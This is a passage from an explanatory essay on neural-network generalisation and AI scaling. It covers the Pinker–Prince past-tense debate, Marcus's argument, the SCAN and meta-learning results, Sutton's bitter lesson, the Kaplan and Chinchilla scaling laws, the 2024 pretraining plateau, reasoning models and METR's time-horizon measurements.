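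Pinker and Prince also objected to the explanation of children's errors. The network got worse on irregular verbs just when its trainers raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent. In children's speech, that share stayed near 50 per cent before and during the period of errors. Pinker and Prince also sketched a small set of competing rules, each of which grew stronger with use, and showed that these rules could also produce a stage of saying "speaked", so the errors were poor evidence for either theory.

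The two camps went on testing people for years. McClelland and Patterson describe the disagreement in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. Pinker's theory predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that it applies regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and that brain damage can destroy it separately from the memory for irregular verbs. The network account predicts the opposite on all three points.

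The engineering dispute has a clearer result. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried the same task with an encoder-decoder, which reads a word into an internal state one sound at a time and then produces the past tense the same way. It needs no triples. They concluded that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms do not apply to such networks, even when the task is not simplified. So Pinker and Prince were largely right about the 1986 network, but most of its faults were not faults of networks in general, much as had happened with *Perceptrons*.

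### Marcus's argument about the training range

One of Pinker and Prince's examples raised a harder problem. English speakers who can pronounce the German "ch" in "Bach" know that the past tense of a verb "to Bach" would end in a *t* sound, although no English word contains that "ch". They can apply the past-tense rule to a sound they haven't met in English words.

Gary Marcus turned this into a general argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He observed that anyone told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can infer "frum", even if they have never seen either word before. He argued that the popular networks of the time could not extend a universal rule like this to items outside the range of their training.

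The simplest such rule is "output equals input". Suppose a network has four input units and four output units, one of each for every digit of a binary number, and its trainers show it only even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary.

| Number | Input | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 0010 | 0010 | 0010 |
| 4 (training) | 0100 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 10 (training) | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
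| 7 (test) | 0111 | 0111 | 0110 |

The last input unit is 0 in every training example. Under the perceptron rule, a weight changes only when its input is on, so the weights from this unit stay at their starting value of zero. The last output unit learns to stay off, and it stays off even when the input is an odd number. Backpropagation also leaves these weights unchanged, because the gradient for a weight is multiplied by its input, which is always zero here. Adding layers or training for longer would not change them either.

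"Copy the number" and "copy three digits and then write 0" fit the training data equally well, so the network has not made a logical mistake. People simply prefer the first rule, and a network can be designed to learn it. If all four positions share one weight for copying, the 1s in the first three positions train that weight, and the network copies the last digit as well. Convolutional networks share weights across an image in this way. Marcus could reply that a shared weight is an operation that applies to any digit, and so a small piece of symbol manipulation. He had said that an architecture of that kind might escape the limit.

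The other remedy is to show the network some odd numbers during training. Once the last digit varies, the weights from it change and the failure disappears. Marcus's argument is therefore strongest for features that training leaves out entirely. By his argument, networks will fail on cases outside the training data, however large the dataset, but advocates of scaling can hope that few of the cases people care about will lie there.

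### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested how modern networks handled new combinations. They introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. They trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, including LSTMs, and divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways. They ran the third test with two different commands.

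| Training set | Test set | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" by itself, and commands without "jump" | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |

The random split shows that the networks had not just memorised whole commands. One scored about 93 per cent on new commands after training on only 4 per cent of the set. But the networks failed almost completely when every test command combined "jump" with other words, even though they had seen "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice" and practised "jump" thousands of times.

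"Turn left" was much easier because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had produced that action in many contexts. They had produced a jump only by itself. Lake and Baroni looked at the internal state for each command and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", whereas "jump" was not close to anything. The network therefore had no basis for treating "jump" as another verb of the same kind. Even the successes were peculiar, since one network that could "jump right and turn left twice" could not "jump right and turn left".

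Accuracy rose gradually with more examples. After training on 8 different combinations with "jump", the best network got 38.3 per cent of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4 per cent. Someone who had grasped the rule would not need 32 examples. In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy" to the English–French training data 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 constructions in the training data.

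SCAN is a harsh test because the networks had learned only 13 words, while a person who hears "dax twice" already knows thousands of verbs. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. The follow-up *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested a network on new combinations of words it had been trained on in other combinations, and found considerable generalisation but still no sign of systematic rules.

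Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, although *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any rule. The recurrent network described in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), which handles word order separately from word meaning, did substantially better than other recurrent networks on the "jump" test. Its designers had built part of the solution into it, as with the shared weight for copying digits, but they had not written any rules for "twice" or "jump".

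### Training a network to recombine

Lake and Baroni suggested in their first paper that a network might learn to look for rules if it practised on many small problems with different rules. They tried this six years later in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a standard network design and changing only how they trained it.

They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. In each training episode, the network receives a few worked examples in a tiny invented language and has to interpret a new combination of words. Suppose "dax" means a red dot, "wif" means a green dot and "dax fep" means three red dots. The network must work out that "wif fep" means three green dots. The words have different meanings in the next episode, so the network can't rely on memorising them and has to learn a general way of using the examples.

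*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* compares seven models with people. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, who sometimes depart from strict rules in predictable ways. Ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic, and only the MLC network was both flexible and systematic. According to a New York University report by James Devitt, it matched and sometimes beat the human participants, and the network and the people both did better than GPT-4. Baroni said in the report that language models still struggled with such tasks, "though they have gotten better in recent years".

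This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary networks can't be systematic. It is a weaker answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, who asked why minds are always systematic, because here two researchers had to design a curriculum to make the network systematic. The method also fixed only one of the SCAN failures. The network learned to use a new word in familiar constructions but still could not produce sequences longer than those in its training.

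Language models had by then overcome that failure in another way. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a descendant of GPT-3 14 worked examples and asked it to split each SCAN command into shorter commands, solve the shortest first and build up from there. It got more than 99 per cent of the long commands right. When the same model reasoned step by step without first splitting the command, it scored about 16 per cent, no better than Lake and Baroni's small recurrent networks after training on 16,990 commands. The comparison is rough because the model had so few examples. Still, the enormous increase in size was not enough without a better procedure. The method also relied in small part on symbolic processing, because a short program expanded expressions such as "jump three times" into the final list of actions.

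### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often test recombination with facts. For example, a model that has learned who Barack's wife is and where Michelle was born may be asked where Barack's wife was born. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) uses an artificial world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model sees every fact in training, but it never sees 2,000 of the facts combined with another. It is then tested on combinations that use those 2,000 facts.

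Boshi Wang and colleagues, who introduced this design in 2024, found that after very long training a transformer could combine facts in new ways if each had appeared in some other combination during training. It almost always failed with facts that had appeared only alone, as Lake and Baroni's networks had with "jump". Wang and colleagues found that the model looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and that a fact that had never come second in training was not stored in the upper layers. Making the layers share weights helped. Writing down "Michelle" before looking up her birthplace also helps in principle, since each step then needs only one fact.

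Failures of this kind should become rarer as a model sees more parts in more contexts. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) cites a supporting result from Wold and colleagues (2025), who found that generalisation to new combinations depends on how the parts are distributed in the training data. They measured this distribution with entropy, which is higher when parts occur in a more even mixture. Larger datasets usually bring more variety, so scaling should help, but a smaller, more varied dataset may help more than a larger, repetitive one.

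Published results nevertheless conflict. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and Yuan (2026) blame researchers' makeshift ways of dividing training from test data. In some tests, a new combination is equivalent to one the model has already learned. Suppose a model has learned to sort a list and then remove the odd numbers, which turns 3, 8, 2 into 2, 8. If the test is to remove the odd numbers first and then sort, the answer is the same, so the model can pass without recombining anything. Pruthi and colleagues found that such equivalences can make models that answer directly look significantly better at generalising than they are. They showed this with Llama3-8B, a small language model from 2024, on a test of working out what computer code will output. Some tests also use parts that training did not cover properly, which can encourage models to rely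 on shortcuts.

Models still struggle with harder questions about the real world. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, April 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice questions in 17 languages. Each requires a model to recall a complete set of things and then perform operations on it. Such a question might ask how many European Union members use the euro and have a Mediterranean coast. The weaknesses persisted across models of different sizes. Extra computation when answering added at most 4.35 percentage points, and letting models look up information added at most 3.78.

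These results don't necessarily mean that models can't recombine what they know. The European Union has 27 members, and a model that classifies each one correctly 99 per cent of the time would get the whole list right only about 76 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. Greater reliability on each item would then raise the score without any change in how the model reasons. Looking things up helped only a little, which suggests that bad recall isn't the whole explanation, unless the searches returned incomplete lists. Putting the full list in the question would test this, because a model that still failed would have a problem with the operations rather than with its memory.

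## Why more computation was expected to be enough

Advocates of scaling argued from history instead of answering every objection to neural networks separately. They said that methods able to use more computation had repeatedly overtaken methods built on human expertise. From 2020, they could also cite measurements of how much a language model improves when its developers use more computation to train it.

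### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He sees the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, and the program improves for a while. Progress then levels off, and a rival method that relies on huge amounts of search or learning overtakes the program. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted methods based on their own understanding of chess or speech to win.

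The pattern depends on the falling price of computation. Suppose expert knowledge lets a program match a rival that uses ten times as much computation. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, a dollar will buy ten times as much in less than seven years, which is not much longer than many research projects last. The expert program gets cheaper computation too, so the argument also assumes that it benefits less. Sutton holds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using extra computation, although he accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict.

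His four main examples fit the pattern to different degrees.

| Field | What won, in Sutton's account | What people still built in |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep search on special hardware | Thousands of features for judging a position |
| Go | Search, with learning from self-play | The rules and a procedure for searching moves |
| Speech | Statistical models, then deep learning | In the statistical models, pronunciation dictionaries |
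| Vision | Deep networks | Convolutional layers |

Go is the strongest evidence for his view. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version by 100 games to 0. Computer vision also supports his view, and the trend there continued after he wrote. In 2020 researchers at Google found that transformers without convolution did worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but matched or overtook them when both were trained on 300 million.

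The speech example supports the argument less clearly. Sutton begins with a 1970s DARPA competition, but the best system in it, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, ran a fast search through grammar and pronunciations that people had written by hand. Statistical models took over in the following decade. Chess is evidence for computation but not for neural networks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no neural network, and Sutton notes that learning did not play a big role in it. A symbolic researcher could also have concluded from that match that more computation helps.

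Sutton also chose only cases in which using more computation succeeded. Minsky and Papert had reported that building larger perceptrons seldom helped, and no amount of computation would have trained Widrow's second layer in 1965 without a suitable learning rule. The lesson therefore applies only to methods that keep improving as computation grows. The essay names search and learning as two such methods but doesn't explain how to recognise others in advance. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can", so his lesson does not endorse training on ever more human text, and he later criticised language models.

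### How loss falls with computation

Scaling laws gave researchers a way to check whether a particular method keeps improving. Researchers measure a language model by its loss, which is its average error at predicting text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over all the tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the correct token after the first three words is "chocolate". If a model gives one correct token a probability of ½ and the next a probability of ⅛, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have the same loss.

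Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found in 2017 that error falls predictably with more data and computation, as TIME recounts. At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) then measured the effect for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The loss L followed a formula of the same form whichever resource was in short supply.

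| Scarce resource | Formula | Exponent α | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | L = (Nc/N)^α | 0.076 | Nc = 8.8 × 10¹³ weights |
| Tokens of training text, D | L = (Dc/D)^α | 0.095 | Dc = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens |
| Computation, C | L = (Cc/C)^α | 0.050 | Cc = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days |

A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. The exponent determines how fast the loss falls. The constants Nc, Dc and Cc only set the height of each curve, and they depend on how engineers split the text into tokens. The formula for computation assumes that developers choose the best model size for the computation they have and that they have enough text.

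Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 |

So diminishing returns were part of the case for scaling from the beginning, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed them out. But the returns were very regular, which encouraged developers. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A developer could therefore train small models, fit the curve and estimate how well a much larger one would perform. OpenAI used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3,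 which had more than 100 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. The study's formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that budget, and the actual loss was about 1.73. The two figures come from different collections of text, so the agreement is only approximate, but it is impressive for a forecast so far outside the measured range.

The same paper predicted where the curve for computation would break. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that efficient training needs only slightly more text as computation grows. But the amount of text limits how low the loss can go, and that limit falls more slowly than the loss predicted from computation. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion weights and a loss of 1.7, though the figures for computation and weights could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that language models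 might reach their best possible performance there, having extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 was trained with more than a third of that computation.

### The Chinchilla correction

The crossing came from a mistaken estimate of how much text to use. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the large models of 2020 and 2021 on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion.

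Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Engineers normally reduce it gradually over a planned run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through. At that point a run has not yet taken its final small steps, so short training looked worse than it is. This favoured small models trained for a long time at small budgets, and so the ideal model size seemed to grow faster with the budget than it does. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million weights, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

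To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. They also fitted a new formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. A and α determine how much having too few weights adds to the loss, and B and β do the same for having too little text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants did not fit the data, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although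 Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, which imply about 20.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | E | Cost of limited weights | Cost of limited text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

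Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text, so making the model larger would have helped little. The correction also largely removes the predicted crossing. If text grows with the square root of computation, the limit set by data falls with an exponent of 0.0475, almost as fast as the computation curve, whose exponent is 0.050. Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in TIME that GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much computation as GPT-3. That amount is well past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail.

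The term E also limits the worked example. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.82 on this dataset, so a model with a loss of 1.97 could never halve that loss. The simple power law is an approximation that holds while a model's loss is far above that minimum.

### What a lower loss says about ability

A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next token, but not which abilities it will have or when they will appear. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that what models can do could change suddenly even while the curve stayed smooth, just as smooth economic growth doesn't show which inventions contributed to it.

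In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored about the same as guessing while large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have forecast them by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later that many of the jumps came from strict scoring, such as giving credit for a ten-step answer only if all ten steps are right.

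| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on single steps can rise steadily while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that several supposed jumps became smooth curves when they gave partial credit. This explains much of the suddenness, but the jump in usefulness is real, because a sum with eight of ten digits correct is useless to someone who needs the right answer. Forecasters would also need to know how a given loss translates into accuracy on each step, and the scaling laws don't provide that.

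Even developers with long records of loss have found it difficult to translate loss into specific abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's loss figures for the first time. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 and that further "transformative capabilities" should come between 0.68 and 0.70. He could name mathematics because those results had already been achieved. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

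Exam scores have the opposite problem. They flatten as they approach 100 per cent even if the models keep improving, which can make progress seem to stop. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plotted scores on a harder version of MMLU against computation and concluded from the curve that each further tenfold increase in computation would soon add only one or two points. Shukla also applied to computation the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues had measured for the number of weights. The number of weights should grow only as the square root of computation, so the exponent for computation is about half as large.

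### The plateau of 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training, had plateaued. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, had been OpenAI's chief scientist and was one of the best-known advocates of scaling. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". He added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

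The Information had also reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at programming. According to Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, OpenAI staff and other researchers attributed this to a shortage of good text and to training on text written by older models, which made the new ones resemble them. Marcus, who had been predicting a wall since 2022, told TIME, "Now it seems like we are stuck." But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "there is no wall".

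All of these people had something to gain. Altman and Anthropic needed investors to believe in larger models, while Sutskever had just founded a company with much less computing power than its rivals. Sevilla's explanation was that staff at the leading companies had expected far too much from the next model, and that nobody yet had the chips to repeat the hundredfold increase in computation from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under the 2020 law, a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 21 per cent and a tenfold increase by only 11, so a smaller increase was bound to disappoint anyone who expected another improvement as large as GPT-4.

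OpenAI's loss figures can now be used to check Sutskever's claim that pretraining at his former company had stalled. They were measured on a fixed set of the company's own program code, which is much more predictable than ordinary text, so they can't be compared with the losses in the tables above. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was barely better, so Sutskever was right. But GPT-4.5, the name under which OpenAI released Orion, was larger than the models around it and had a clearly lower loss, about level with the much later GPT-5.5. A bigger model therefore still predicted text better, and the stall was in the series of models that OpenAI chose to build on.

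The loss began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would explain both the stall and the recovery. If the 2020 exponent held for this code, the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken about 37 times as much computation. The published figures don't separate the effect of extra chips from that of better data and methods. Raschka, who had maintained throughout that pretraining was not plateauing, would like to see the loss plotted against computation.

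The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because recent models train on more code and OpenAI measures them on code. Results from open models, which anyone can download, make this less likely. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 of them on web text, code and other material and found that the losses on all three rose and fell together. The loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, according to figures published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer.

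### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

While pretraining stalled, developers found other uses for computation. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the simplest form of this training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn from solutions that no person wrote.

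*Learning to reason with LLMs*, from OpenAI, reports that o1 improved steadily both with more reinforcement learning during training and with more time to reason about each question. *T1* (2025) reproduced the effect with an open model of 32 billion weights on problems from a mathematics competition. Longer answers raised the model's score, and raised it more after further reinforcement learning. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

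*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows that capability can rise substantially without a matching improvement in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated that among open models with equal loss released between January 2025 and July 2026, later ones gained 6.9 points a year on a similar index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress would therefore have continued even if pretraining loss had not improved, though closed models may differ.

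These axes also have diminishing returns. Obsolete points out that OpenAI's chart for o1 has a logarithmic scale for computation, with no figures on it. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. If ten times as much reasoning added 10 points, raising the score from 50 to 80 would take 1,000 times as much reasoning per question.

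### Did the scaling hypothesis fail?

The strong form of the scaling hypothesis was that researchers should train larger and larger versions of the same network. People who think it failed can point out that a company that did only this after GPT-4 would have missed most of the next two years' progress. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that its gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. On this view, o1 was the idea that critics had said scaling would need, and Sutskever's age of discovery began when he said it would.

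Others think scaling moved to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The first is a form of learning and the second resembles search, the two methods Sutton named in 2019. Advocates did not invent this explanation afterwards to save the theory. Branwen's 2020 essay had already included reinforcement learning, and Sevilla told TIME that in July 2023, more than a year before o1, Epoch AI had described the gains from using more computation when a model answers. Gains from pretraining also turned out not to have ended.

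The disagreement is mostly about what "known methods" covers. The hypothesis did badly as a forecast that text prediction alone would produce the next advances, although no one has tested it fully by pretraining a vastly larger model and doing no further training. The broader version did well, but it is harder to disprove, because hardly any success could count against it if every technique that benefits from computation counts as scaling. It could still have failed if o1's scores had stopped rising after a little reinforcement learning, since developers would have had nowhere to use their computation, but the scores kept rising.

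Training data and model designs also improved alongside computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data let a model reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests with 12 times less computation, and better designs with 3.7 times less. Engineers made these improvements, partly by training other networks to pick out useful web pages. Patel and Han caution that these numbers may understate the importance of designs, because many design changes made very large training runs possible.

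### Data, money and chips in 2026

If text has to grow with the square root of computation, 100 times the computation requires ten times the text. Developers want even more, because a small model trained for a very long time is cheaper to run than a large one. Patel and Han say that leading models now train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. At that upper limit, 2,000 tokens per weight, a model of Chinchilla's size would need 140 trillion tokens. Choosing only the best pages shrinks the supply, and a model trained dozens of times on the same pages learns less than one trained on a larger, rougher collection. Developers also train on text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace human text, which they consider a crucial open question. Reinforcement learning needs less text, but it works most easily where a program can check the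 answers.

Cost is a different kind of limit, because it depends on what a better model is worth. In 2024 Brown asked whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said, "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." He saw having models reason for longer as a way around this, but it shifts part of the cost from the developer to the user. OpenAI initially charged six times as much per token for o1 as for GPT-4o, according to Obsolete. But the price of running models had fallen almost a thousandfold in under two years.

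The supply of chips limits every form of scaling. Sevilla estimated in 2024 that a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation would need up to a million graphics processors, when the largest cluster had 100,000. Computation for reinforcement learning could grow faster than the total for a time because it started as a small share. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* explains that once reasoning training takes up a large part of a developer's computation, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was growing about fourfold a year. If it began at 1 per cent of the total and grew tenfold every four months, it would reach this limit in about ten months. After that, developers could expand it only by obtaining more chips, using them more efficiently or taking them away from something else.

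## Whether progress is linear, exponential or levelling off

In 2025 and 2026, people looking at much the same record of AI models concluded that progress was linear, exponential or about to level off. Some of the disagreement was about the facts, but more of it came from the choice of unit. The same model can score 10 points more than its predecessor on an exam, finish tasks ten times as long and have taken ten times as much computation to train.

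### Exponential effort and linear results

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress is roughly linear. In his view, ability grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, much as the scaling laws suggest, and because those resources have grown exponentially, ability has risen at a roughly constant rate.

Suppose a model's test score rises by 10 points whenever computation grows tenfold. If computation grows by a factor of g every year, the score rises by 10 × log₁₀ g points a year.

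| Yearly growth in computation | Points gained per year | Computation after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 7.8 | 7,776 times as much |
| 2.5 times | 4.0 | 98 times as much |
| 1.4 times (doubling every two years) | 1.5 | 5.7 times as much |

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. On the assumption above, that slowdown would cut yearly progress about in half. Four points a year is still steady progress, but it could look like a plateau to someone used to eight. Nesov thinks much of the talk of a plateau comes from inflated expectations, because people expected quality to improve cheaply and it never did.

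He also doubts that progress will stop when companies can no longer multiply their spending, because chips will still get cheaper (see the last row of the table). He expects progress to slow to about a third of its pace at some point after 2029 to 2032, so an improvement as large as that of the previous two and a half years would take about eight years.

Nesov admits that his argument is not quantitative. He also leaves open how much improved methods contribute. If they cut the computation needed for a given score to a third every year, a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computation has the effect of a 7.5-fold increase, and the score rises by 8.8 points a year. Progress would still be linear, but nobody could predict its speed from chip sales alone.

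### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence for exponential progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

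The original suite had 170 tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 were single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, 97 were software tasks of up to about 30 hours, and seven were AI research tasks of at least eight hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gave them the same instructions as the models and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

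METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

α measures the model's ability, and β measures how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The table shows a model with α = 6 and β = 1, which has a horizon of 64 minutes.

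| Task length (minutes) | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

Time horizons are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line. Later estimates of the doubling time have been shorter.

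| Estimate from | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2024 | About 185 days |
| August 2025 | 2025 up to then | About 135 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

The August 2025 figures come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The January figure comes from METR (2026), which had just enlarged its task suite; the old tasks gave 109 days for the same period. METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the 3.6-month figure and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working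 week.

Each model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most in 2025, so one or two lucky successes could lengthen a model's measured horizon considerably. In a METR note (2026), a staff member had "no idea" whether the true horizon of one Claude model was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete them.

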